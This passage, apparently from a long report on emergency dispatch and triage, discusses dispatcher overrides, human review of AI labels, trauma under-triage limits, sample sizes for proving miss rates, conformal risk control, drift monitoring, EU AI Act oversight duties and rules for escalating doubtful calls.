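The evidence for some of these is weak. The 46.7% is seven of 15 patients, from 745 calls that were presumably mostly about expected deaths. All seven qualify only on the hospital figure, which leaves out everyone the crew didn't take to hospital. If none of those people had a time-critical outcome, and the patients with records were typical of those who travelled, the share of fainting callers with a time-critical outcome falls from 10% to 6%. For Alpha allergic reactions it falls only to 20%, and for Alpha heart problems to 12%.

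Allergic reactions are the most convincing case. Levy and colleagues warn that some of their diagnosis groups were broad enough to include mild illness, which could inflate the hospital figure, but crews also gave time-critical treatment on 7.6% of allergic-reaction calls, compared with 1.4% of Alpha calls in general.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Charlie-level abdominal pain, with almost 20,000 calls, met the test for safe to hold. The paper gives a rate of 1.2% for time-critical hospital outcomes in this group, but that is a share of all calls. As a share of patients with a hospital record, which is how the table above reports its figures, it would be about 3%, still under the limit. An Echo-level structure fire also met the test, because crews took hardly anyone to hospital from most fires. It's unlikely that any service would hold back an ambulance from a house fire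 for that reason.

A defender of strict protocols could reply that if Alpha allergic reactions are dangerous, the agency should change the entry for that card and level, so that every dispatcher gets it right without needing a hunch. This works for any group common enough to show up in the data, but not for the man with the unusual headache, whose case is too rare to have its own entry. The best argument for overrides is therefore about rare cases, and a study of average outcomes is badly suited to testing it.

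### Two ideas of what a rule is for

Andrew Hale and David Borys describe this disagreement in general terms in *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), a review of research on workplace safety rules. In their model 1, experts decide in advance how to do a job safely and write rules that limit what staff may do. Managers treat departures from the rules as violations to eliminate. In model 2, the staff are the experts. Rules are local and always incomplete, and much of a worker's skill is in adapting them to situations the rule-writers didn't foresee. Hale and Borys wanted to combine the two models, with managers using departures to learn where a rule needs work.

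Dispatch leans towards model 1. IAED Journal's *Doing It Right From the Top* approvingly quotes a rule that dispatchers follow the script and use "freelance questioning" only to add to the scripted questions, not to replace them. But even IAED Journal's *The Use of Guidelines Is a Dispatch Placebo*, which argues for scripts over looser guidelines, cites an explanation of how scripts still depend on dispatchers' sound judgement. The hundreds of proposals behind version 11.0 are also close to what Hale and Borys had in mind.

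Braunschweiger's conditions for overrides also combine the models. The dispatcher acts at once and writes down the reason, and a quality improvement unit reviews the call afterwards. If ten dispatchers in a year raise the priority of headache calls for the same reason, the reviewers have found a question missing from the protocol.

An AI classifier that follows its instructions perfectly would satisfy model 1 better than any person could, but it would not produce those notes. A service that automates the label would need another way to find out where its categories fit badly, such as crews' reports of patients who needed more than they got.

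### Up but never down

The rule that dispatchers may raise a response but not lower it protects callers from several kinds of bad judgement. A dispatcher may think a caller is exaggerating, recognise the voice of someone who rings every week, or feel pressure to keep the last ambulance in reserve. Hospital nurses face similar pressure to downgrade patients when beds are short. A mistaken downgrade may also be hard to discover, because the crew that would have found the dying patient doesn't go.

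The cost depends on how well dispatchers choose. Take 1,000 calls with a non-urgent code, of which 50 are really urgent, and suppose dispatchers raise 80 of them:

| | Urgent calls caught | Needless urgent responses | Needless responses per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers choose at random | 4 | 76 | 19 |
| Dispatchers choose well | 20 | 60 | 3 |

If Clawson and colleagues interpret the London figures correctly, real dispatchers perform like those in the top row. Their overrides would be worthwhile only for a service that considered a miss at least 19 times as bad as a needless urgent response, and such a service should send an urgent response to all 1,000. Overrides by good dispatchers would be worthwhile at a ratio of 3 to 1.

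In both rows, the service sends 80 more urgent responses than it planned for in its table, and no dispatcher can cancel one. The increases then build up in three ways.

Overrides can add up within a single call. If a call-taker, a dispatcher and a supervisor are each allowed to raise the priority of 5% of the non-urgent calls that reach them, together they can raise about 14%.

Revisions to the table can have the same bias. The committee raises a code when a missed emergency leads to a complaint or an inquest, but people don't complain about a siren they didn't need. Quebec's committee raised about four times as many codes as it lowered in 2023, which fits this pattern, although it may have had good reasons for each change. Old assumptions can also persist. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* suggests that the very high over-triage of people in transport accidents may date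 from a time when crashes more often caused major injuries.

The last way is specific to machine learning. Suppose an AI labels 30% of calls urgent, staff raise 5% of the others, and the supplier then retrains the model on the final labels as if they were correct. If the model learns those labels faithfully and staff go on raising 5% of whatever it calls non-urgent, it will label 46% of calls urgent after five rounds, without anyone having decided that it should. Keeping the original label next to the override, and training on what crews found, would prevent this.

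Scott and Clawson defend the preference for over-triage by comparing it to golf, where a putt that runs past the hole is sometimes acceptable but a short one can never go in. Unlike an overlong putt, however, a needless siren response can affect other people by taking the only free ambulance.

Under a raise-only rule, a service can lower responses only by changing the response table, so someone must be responsible for doing that. When the fire district in Tualatin, Oregon, adopted priority dispatch in 1985, it went from using lights and siren on every call to 38% of calls, and its average response time rose by 27 seconds, from 4:31 to 4:58. Scott and Clawson report that a growing number of services now send all Bravo responses without the siren, "apparently" very safely. A sensible arrangement would let an individual dispatcher raise the response to a single call on a hunch, and let a committee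 lower the response for a whole code on evidence like that of Levy and colleagues.

### What people do with a machine's label

Everything so far assumes that people who can override a label will use that power sensibly. When a machine assigns the label, the usual worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other available information contradicts it. For instance, Spanish police officers rarely change the risk scores their software gives domestic violence cases. But people can also ignore a machine's answer when it is correct.

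An early randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch found more of the latter. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated every second whether the patient's heart had stopped. Recognising an arrest lets the dispatcher talk the caller through chest compressions. Whenever the model suspected an arrest, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert.

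Across 169,049 calls, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5%. But its alerts made little difference. Among the arrests the model had detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with an alert and 90.5% without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They were also no faster with an alert.

Dispatchers who had just heard a caller describe a breathing patient had good reason to trust their own judgement over an alert, because about 82% of the alerts were false. The trial also had little chance of showing a benefit. It included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of those unaided. Following every alert could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had used to plan the trial's size.

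If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Many services would accept that trade for a condition that kills within minutes, but the people who write the response table should make that decision. Copenhagen had left it to each dispatcher on each call. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and they also wanted a model with fewer false alarms.

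Later work took up both problems. The alerts had come without reasons, and *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) both use the Copenhagen tool as a case study of when a system should give them. NeuroNews International's *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke* describes a Danish model that found 63% of strokes in calls from 2021, compared with 52.7% for the call handlers. It also raised fewer false alarms. Of the calls it flagged, 24.9% were real strokes, compared with 17.1% for the call handlers. A dispatcher would have more reason to listen to that model, but these figures compare it with call handlers working alone and don't show what they would do with its advice. A Norwegian project, Helse Bergen's *Artificial Intelligence Support in Medical Emergency Calls (AISMEC)*,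 aims to combine what the caller says with the patient's hospital history, medication and blood tests, which dispatchers can't get by listening.

Members of the public benefit even less from a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what they would do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

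| | Right course of action | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| People using the models | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

The control group did about as well as the others at choosing what to do, and better at naming a condition. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

Information was lost at two points. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out part of the scenario, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other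 was told to lie down in a dark room.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a model's score on complete written cases doesn't show how well it would do with a frightened caller. Models also did better with simulated patients than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related, so simulated patients were no substitute either. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, points out that clinicians spend much of their training learning to reach a diagnosis from incomplete accounts.

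Even trained professionals don't always work well with AI. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors diagnosed cases only slightly better with a language model. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### When a second judgement reduces error

Suppose a classifier gets a share e of its labels wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong labels and spoils a share s of the right ones. The review reduces the number of errors only if:

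e × c > (1 − e) × s

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong labels and spoils 3% of the right ones:

| Classifier's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors after review |
|---|---|
| 200 | 124 |
| 100 | 77 |
| 20 | 39 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but doubles the errors of the best classifier, because there are so many right labels to spoil. A service that keeps the same review procedure while its AI improves could therefore pass from the top row to the bottom one without noticing. (The formula counts all errors equally. If the reviewer mostly corrects missed emergencies and mostly spoils labels by raising them, the review may still be worth having.)

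A reviewer who approves everything has c and s both at zero, so the service makes the same errors as before, except that a person has now approved them. Reviewers are likely to do this when they see only what the machine saw, have a few seconds per case, and must justify in writing changing a label but not accepting it. Review is much more likely to help when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, like the triage nurse who can see that a patient is grey.

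Even a qualified second person doesn't guarantee an improvement. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* covers 25,025 Swedish calls from 2015. Dispatchers had a registered nurse's support on 1,302 of them. The priority matched the ambulance crew's assessment on 41.5% of the calls with a nurse and 50.7% of those without, and under-triage was 32.0% and 22.9% respectively. The most likely explanation is that dispatchers asked for a nurse on the difficult calls, so the study doesn't show that nurses made the labels worse. But a service can't cite the nurses' involvement as evidence that its labels are right.

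A service can measure c and s by giving reviewers recorded calls, some with deliberately wrong labels, and counting how many wrong labels they correct and how many right labels they change. It can also have them label some calls before they see the machine's answer and others after. If they agree with the machine's mistakes far more often after seeing its answer, they are deferring to it, and the service should collect their judgement before showing them the label.

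## Setting and proving a limit on misclassification

A service that relies on a classifier has to decide how many errors it will accept. The best-known numerical limits come from the American College of Surgeons (ACS) and apply to ambulance crews choosing between a trauma centre and an ordinary hospital. Crews should take at most 5% of seriously injured patients to an ordinary hospital, and at most 35% of less seriously injured patients to a trauma centre.

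### Where the 5% comes from

*National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) explains that under-triage has the tighter limit because more patients die when crews take them to the wrong hospital. It cites a study in which seriously injured adults had 20% lower hospital mortality at top-level trauma centres. This explains why the limit should be low, but not why it should be 5% instead of 3% or 10%. The Dutch Health Care Institute chose 10%, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*.

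The ACS limits have also changed. EAST's *Triage of the Trauma Patient*, an older guideline from American trauma surgeons, gives 5% to 10% for under-triage and 30% to 50% for over-triage. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a Swiss hospital study, dates the lower over-triage range of 25% to 35% to a 2014 revision. But *Accuracy of prehospital triage protocols in selecting severely injured patients*, by van Rein, Houwert and colleagues, gives the ACS limit for over-triage as 50%. Whether a trauma system with 45% over-triage meets the ACS limit therefore depends on which paper's figure its managers use.

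The current standards for trauma centres, in the American College of Surgeons' (ACS) *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025), require centres to review their over-triage and under-triage rates but set no figure for either. Asked whether the older under-triage requirements still apply, the ACS replies in its *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* that centres should use only the 2022 edition and that their reviews should flag both kinds of error. That edition does set a figure for the surgeon's response time, which is easier to measure. At the larger centres, the surgeon must reach the bedside within 15 minutes in at least 80% of top-level call-outs.

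The 5% limit has also spread to decisions it wasn't made for. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* found no agreed limit for remote triage and set its own before the analysis: 5% for urgent under-triage, 15% for non-urgent under-triage and 30% for over-triage. The ACS figure was one of the reference points for the 5%. Setting the limits in advance was good practice. But the harm from missing an emergency in a chat at home may be quite different from the harm of taking a crash victim to the wrong hospital, so the same percentage can allow much more harm.

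### How often trauma systems meet the targets

Few studies compare what staff did with what they would have done by following the written criteria exactly. *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (2022), a systematic review, covers 17 studies. Researchers made this comparison for crews' decisions in one group of patients. The Swiss hospital study made a similar comparison for trauma team call-outs.

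| | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| American crews, as they practised | 33.8% | 12.2% |
| The same patients, criteria applied strictly | 8.9% | 64.2% |
| Swiss hospital, as staff practised | 20% | 76% |
| The same hospital, criteria applied strictly | 4.6% | 87% |

(The two studies may use different denominators for over-triage, so the figures are comparable only within each pair.)

Only the last row meets the under-triage target, and it has by far the most over-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no trauma system that includes all its hospitals currently keeps under-triage within the Dutch or American limit with acceptable over-triage.

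Results for call-outs inside hospitals are no better. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* pools seven studies in which between 15.3% and 84.6% of severely injured patients didn't get a full trauma team. The pooled figure is 52.2%, ten times the target.

Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, followed 281,268 injured adults in Ontario over 11 years. Of the 37,174 with severe injuries, 63.5% went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. Ontario's over-triage rate was 12.3% when calculated as a share of patients with minor injuries, well within the ACS limit, but 52.9% when calculated as a share of patients who arrived at trauma centres, well above it.

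### How many cases it takes to prove a limit

Suppose a classifier really misses a share p of critical cases. The chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent critical cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a perfect score would be surprising, so a tester who sees one can reject that value of p. The largest value the tester can't reject is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

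A perfect score on 300 critical cases therefore supports a claim that the classifier misses at most 1%. If 5% of calls are critical, the tester needs about 6,000 calls to find 300 critical ones. Every miss raises the number required:

| Misses found | Critical cases needed for "at most 5%" | Critical cases needed for "at most 1%" | Calls needed for "at most 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 5,980 |
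| 1 | 93 | 473 | 9,460 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 12,560 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 15,460 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If the tester plans for 59 cases but would extend the test to 93 after finding one miss, a classifier with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of the intended 5%.

The smallest test, which allows no misses in 299 critical cases, is also a poor choice for a supplier with a good classifier. A classifier that misses 0.5% of critical cases, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. The larger tests cost more but fail fewer good classifiers.

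The cases must be independent too. ChatGPT Health gave 128 correct answers, but they covered only four textbook emergencies, so the upper bound on its error rate is 53%. If the answers had concerned 128 separate patients, the bound would be 2.3%.

### When the reference labels are wrong

These bounds describe how often the classifier disagrees with the reference standard, which also contains mistakes. Suppose 300 of 6,000 calls are really critical. An expert panel recognises 285 of them and overlooks 15 because the danger isn't apparent over the phone. The classifier labels the same 285 urgent and misses the other 15. The test therefore shows no misses in 285 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate, but the classifier has missed 5% of the critical calls. Testing 60,000 calls would tighten the bound without correcting this error.

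The panel can also mistakenly label non-critical calls as critical. If it does this to 1% of the 5,700 non-critical calls, it adds 57 false emergencies to the 285 real ones. A perfect classifier would then seem to miss 57 of 342, or 17%, and could never pass. The rarer real emergencies are, the more a few false ones distort the result. One remedy is to have a second panel examine every apparent miss, to remove the false ones, and a sample of the cases on which the classifier and first panel agreed, to find mistakes they share.

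Whether a service meets its limit can also depend on the reference standard. In the American patients above, strict use of the criteria gave an under-triage rate of 8.9% when measured by injury score, 4.2% by early need for critical treatment, and 1.6% by death in hospital.

### Choosing a cutoff that meets the limit

The tests above assess a classifier whose cutoff someone has already chosen. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method of the same name that chooses the cutoff so that the classifier meets a limit. The method works with any model that scores each case, and it has five steps.

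1. Set aside n cases that have reference labels and that the model did not train on.
2. Put the possible settings in order from least to most cautious. In dispatch, the setting could be the probability above which a call gets an urgent label, so a lower cutoff is more cautious.
3. Choose a loss that has a known maximum, B, and never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Under-triage qualifies, with 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, because lowering the cutoff can turn a miss into a catch but not the reverse.
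4. Choose the limit, α.
5. Use the least cautious setting at which (total loss on the held-out cases + B) / (n + 1) is at most α.

The extra B counts the next case as having the largest possible loss. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases (the n held-out ones plus itself), its expected loss is at most α.

Take a service that wants to miss at most 5% of critical calls and has 100 critical calls to set aside. It must leave the routine calls out of this set. If it included them, and 5% of all calls were critical, a classifier that labelled nobody urgent would miss only 5% of calls and might appear to comply. These are invented results for five cutoffs:

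| Label urgent above | Critical calls missed, of 100 | (Misses + 1) / 101 | Routine calls labelled urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 14.9% | 4% |
| 30% | 8 | 8.9% | 9% |
| 20% | 5 | 5.9% | 15% |
| 15% | 4 | 4.95% | 21% |
| 10% | 2 | 3.0% | 33% |

The service uses the 15% cutoff. The 20% cutoff missed exactly 5 calls in 100, but it fails because the method also counts the next call as a miss. With fewer than 19 critical calls, no cutoff could pass, even one that missed none, and the method would use the most cautious setting available.

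Nineteen is far fewer than the 59 in the earlier table because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over all the sets of held-out cases the service might have drawn. If the service can adjust its cutoff finely and draws 100 critical calls, there is about a 44% chance that the cutoff it ends up with has a true miss rate above 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same spread in their experiments. They set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in images of the gut, and repeated the exercise with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average was 9.87%, as intended, but the standard deviation was 1.14 points, so many splits must have been over 10%. A regulator who wants 95% confidence in a particular cutoff needs a different method or the larger samples above.

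The method also can't guarantee both ACS targets with a single cutoff. Lowering the cutoff reduces under-triage but increases over-triage, so a service can guarantee a limit on under-triage but can only measure the over-triage that results. Nor can the method guarantee a limit on the total loss from both errors, because that total usually falls at first as the cutoff drops and then rises again. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with losses of this kind, the expected loss can be close to the maximum whatever limit the user chose.

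Their remedy is to replace each case's loss with the largest loss it would have at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but a routine call's loss is largest at the most cautious setting, where everyone gets a siren. The method therefore counts the loss from that siren at every cutoff and may find no cutoff that passes. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a milder version that adjusts the average loss instead of each case's loss, though its guarantee holds only as the sample becomes very large. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. A steadily falling loss makes the chosen setting stable, meaning that one extra case hardly changes it, and stability gives the guarantee. A procedure that is stable for some other reason could therefore have a guarantee too.

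### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Suppose a fifth of the held-out critical callers are older people who have fallen. The classifier misses 12% of them and 3% of everyone else, so its overall miss rate is 4.8%, which meets the limit. If older people who have fallen become two-fifths of critical callers, the overall miss rate rises to 6.6%, even though the classifier has not changed.

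Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for this by giving more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new callers. The correction works if the same description still carries the same risk, so it fails when a new illness turns a mild-sounding cough into an emergency. For changes in general, they prove only that the expected loss can exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the difference between old and new cases.

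Even before the change, the service was missing 12% of older fallers while correctly reporting an overall rate of 4.8%. Differences between groups can be larger in practice. In *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines for Identifying Seriously Injured Persons*, the criteria identified 87.4% of seriously injured children but only 51.8% of older adults. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* reported 39 severely injured patients whom Swedish hospitals missed under the new criteria. Of these, 18 had fallen from a low height, although such falls accounted for only 12% of all patients.

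A service can apply the limit to each group separately by finding the setting that each group requires. It can then use the most cautious setting for everyone, or each group's own setting if the law and the service's ethics allow that. Either way, proving a 1% limit takes about 300 critical cases from each group, or 1,800 for six groups. Small groups, such as speakers of a rare language, may never supply 300.

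### Watching for drift

An error rate that was within its limit last year may exceed it now. When Ontario introduced new criteria for its ambulance crews in 2015, under-triage immediately fell by 15.2% of its previous rate. It then rose by 2.4% a year until March 2020, when the study by Tillmann and colleagues ended. At that pace, the whole gain would be gone after about seven years. The analysis adjusted for patients' age, injuries and frailty, so an ageing population is unlikely to be the full explanation. Crews may have gone back to old habits after the training ended.

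An AI doesn't forget its training in this way, but its supplier may replace the model, and callers, diseases and local services change. The effect can take a long time to detect. Suppose a service has 60 critical calls a quarter and its classifier misses 2% of them. If the service raises an alarm after any quarter with four or more misses, it will have a false alarm about once in 30 quarters. If the miss rate then triples to 6%, the alarm has only about a 49% chance of going off in the next quarter, even if the service finds every miss.

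So it helps to watch figures that change sooner. A service can count daily how often the classifier uses each label, and can see within hours how often crews ask for more help than the label brought. A sudden shift in either figure is a reason to take a fresh sample, though neither is an error rate. When the model version changes, the service should repeat the whole test before the new version assigns any labels.

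### Limiting what a wrong label can do

A service can also accept some wrong labels and limit the harm each one can cause. In the invented ambulance service used for the expected-loss formula, a critical patient lost 60 units with a basic crew and 200 with phone advice alone. If patients labelled routine always get a basic crew, a 5% miss rate gives an expected loss of 3 units per critical patient. If they get only phone advice, the miss rate would have to be 1.5% to keep the loss at 3 units. Proving that the miss rate is at most 5% takes 59 critical cases without a miss, while proving 1.5% takes about 200.

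The service can set this restriction without statistics because it writes its own response table. It can decide that an AI's label may speed up help, or hold a caller in a queue with a promised call back, but may not close a case or refuse an ambulance until a person agrees. This limit holds even for callers unlike anyone in the test set, which no calibration method can guarantee. The service gives up some of the expected savings from automation, and the person must actually consider the case before agreeing.

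A similar rule can guarantee a minimum response. The ACS standards require eight criteria on every trauma centre's list for its highest-level call-out, including a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen, a blood pressure below 90 in an adult, and the emergency physician's discretion. A hospital that introduced an AI could keep these criteria in force, so that the AI could add patients to the top level but never remove one who met a criterion. The hospital would then ban misses of the listed kinds outright and set a statistical limit on the rest.

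### Auditing the low-urgency labels

To count misses, someone has to look among the patients with low-urgency labels. How hard that is depends on how rare the misses are.

In the Quebec dispatch data, crews judged 5.4% of patients given a non-urgent priority to be urgent. A service could check a random sample of 300 such calls every month. At that rate, each sample would contain about 16 misses, enough to estimate the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

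*Undertriage of major trauma patients at a university hospital* describes a much harder case. In 2013, the trauma team at a Norwegian hospital met 369 patients, 85 of them severely injured. Among the 30,075 patients it did not meet, 10 were severely injured, so the team missed 10 of 95, or 10.5%. A random sample of 3,000 of those 30,075 would contain one missed patient on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none. An auditor who found none could not rule out that the team had missed as many as 28 patients, which would be about a quarter of all the severely injured. To prove that the team missed at most 5% of severely injured patients, the auditor would have to read around 13,500 records and find no missed patients.

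A hospital in that position should look first where misses are likely. The American College of Surgeons requires trauma centres to review every trauma death and every injured patient admitted to a non-surgical service, and to tell ambulance services how accurate their triage was. For an AI dispatcher, the equivalent would be to review calls where the caller rang again within a day, the crew asked for backup, or the patient died within a week.

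A targeted search finds only the kinds of miss that someone thought to look for, and callers who stayed at home after phone advice may have no hospital record to search. A small random sample of callers, with follow-up calls, can include the people such a search overlooks. It will rarely prove a tight limit on the miss rate, but it can reveal a type of caller that the classifier handles badly. The service should record how it selected each case, because a miss in the random sample represents many others that were not sampled, unlike a miss found by a complete search.

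### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities among such dispatches, or triage patients in emergency healthcare. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027. A European dispatch centre that buys such a system today therefore has to write its own requirements into the contract.

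The Act requires a supplier to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds and then test the system against them, which is close to the procedure described above. The supplier must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state that level and its metrics in the instructions for use, and keep collecting performance data after the sale. The Act doesn't set a limit on missed emergencies.

The duties on human oversight are more specific. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agency that bans overrides, as many American dispatch centres seem to, would have trouble reconciling that policy with these duties.

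Accuracy protects a buyer less than the share of critical cases missed, since a supplier has some freedom in choosing the metric. If 5% of calls are critical, a system that labels every call as routine is 95% accurate but misses every critical call. A buyer should ask for the share of critical cases missed and the number of critical cases in the test.

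## When to escalate a case instead of applying the protocol

A classifier that meets its error limit still gets some cases wrong, and a service can sometimes identify doubtful cases in advance. *Escalation* means sending a case for further judgement before, or instead of, applying the protocol its label selects.

Suppose a man rings about his father's headache and the classifier rates "routine" as the most likely label. If it labels the father urgent as a precaution and he turns out to be well, this is over-triage, because he got a stronger response than he needed. If a dispatcher rejects the routine label and sends an advanced crew, this is an override. Sending the call to a nurse for a decision is an escalation, and the nurse may still choose the routine label.

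### Chow's rule

Review costs staff time and delays the response, so it is worth having only when acting at once would cost more. Chow turned this into a rule in 1970. The service works out the expected cost of each possible label, as in the example of the feverish patient. The lowest of these is the expected cost of acting now, and the service should:

review when the lowest expected cost of acting > the cost of review

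*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for when to review a case under any table of costs. In the simplest version, every wrong label costs 1 and a review costs c, so the service reviews a case unless the classifier's top probability is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the cutoff is 80%. Any probability above the cutoff, whether 88% or 96%, leads to the same action.

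Emergency services need the version with unequal losses. For example, a missed emergency might count as a loss of 20 units, a needless urgent response as 1, and a review as 0.5.

| Chance of an emergency | Cost of a non-urgent label | Cost of an urgent label | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.99 | Non-urgent label |
| 10% | 2.0 | 0.90 | Review |
| 40% | 8.0 | 0.60 | Review |
| 90% | 18.0 | 0.10 | Urgent label |

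The classifier is equally sure of the true category in the second and fourth rows, but only one of them justifies a review, because it has a 10% chance of being an emergency while the other has a 10% chance of being trivial. The equal-cost rule with an 80% cutoff would review neither.

With these costs, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is between 2.5% and 50%. That range shrinks if waiting for the review harms people. Suppose a review takes staff time worth 0.3 units, and the delay costs a real emergency another 4. At a 10% chance, the review costs 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 units and is still worth having. At 40% it costs 1.9, more than three times the cost of simply sending the siren. The range is now about 2% to 14%. (All of this assumes a reviewer who is always right. A fallible reviewer's expected mistakes belong in the cost of review too.)

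*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A classifier that estimates a 10% risk as 1% will apply the routine protocol to the case without escalating it.

### What can trigger a review

Services can also use triggers that need no probability, and each has a gap.

| A case goes to review when | What the trigger misses |
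|---|---|
| The classifier reports low confidence | Mistakes it makes with high confidence |
| Two classifiers disagree | Mistakes they share |
| The caller mentions a listed danger sign | Dangers not on the list, and signs nobody mentions |
| The case fits no category | An unusual case that sounds like a common one |
| The person has waited past a time limit | Anyone who gets worse before the limit |
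| A later check finds the person worse | Sudden collapse between checks, and people the service can't reach |

How well a confidence trigger works depends on where the confidence score comes from. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) measured what share of cases a system could settle alone if it had to be right on 95% of them. The share was almost zero when the system used a language model's own probability and 42% when it used a recalibrated score.

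*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for emergency departments that makes one prediction from the vital signs and another from the written notes. Its confidence score depends partly on whether the two predictions agree, how many measurements are missing and how long the notes are. Training penalises under-triage more heavily than over-triage. It also penalises the model if its average confidence falls below a target, because otherwise the model could avoid mistakes by referring every patient.

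Disagreement between models is a weak trigger for escalation if the models tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model do. Models from different companies can also share mistakes. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models growing portions of conversations between nurses and patients and asked for a triage level after each portion. The models agreed with each other more than with the correct level, so escalating only when they disagreed would have missed many shared mistakes.

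In the same experiment, two of the models were also asked to list danger signs in the later part of each conversation. They agreed on an average of 3.8 signs in simulated level 1 patients. The models could therefore identify danger signs, but this didn't improve their labels. A separate check could catch some of the labelling errors by sending patients with certain signs to a nurse, whatever their label. The list of signs would have to be short, because the two models also agreed on an average of 1.8 danger signs in the mildest simulated patients. A rule that escalated anyone with any sign would refer a large share of patients.

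*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) helps explain the trigger for cases that fit no category by distinguishing two reasons for a model to abstain. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model can't separate the categories, perhaps because a fact is missing. More training data won't supply that fact, but another question to the caller might. In *novelty rejection*, the case is unlike anything in the training data. A separate filter can check for novelty before the case reaches the classifier. Such a filter works with any classifier, but it usually can't tell where that classifier tends to go wrong. It would also pass the man from the earlier example who loses consciousness soon after a mild headache, if he mentions only the headache, because his words match those of thousands of ordinary callers.

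### The confident error

Raising the confidence threshold lets fewer mistakes through, but people have to review many more answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) simulates a telehealth service that sends confident answers straight to patients and the rest to a nurse or a doctor. It uses 1,006 medical and scientific benchmark questions, of which the model got 454 wrong. The model's confidence was below 50% for three-quarters of those errors, so review would have caught them easily, but it was above 80% for 26 of them. With the threshold at 90%, people had to check 73% of the answers, and 4.1% of the answers that skipped review were still wrong.

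A model that is not overconfident on average can also be overconfident in a small group of cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was, if anything, underconfident overall. In one condition, which mixed signs of Alzheimer's disease with signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, but its mean confidence was 73%. It was slightly less confident when wrong (70%) than when right (76%). Nine trials are very few, but they illustrate why a service should check calibration separately for each kind of case.

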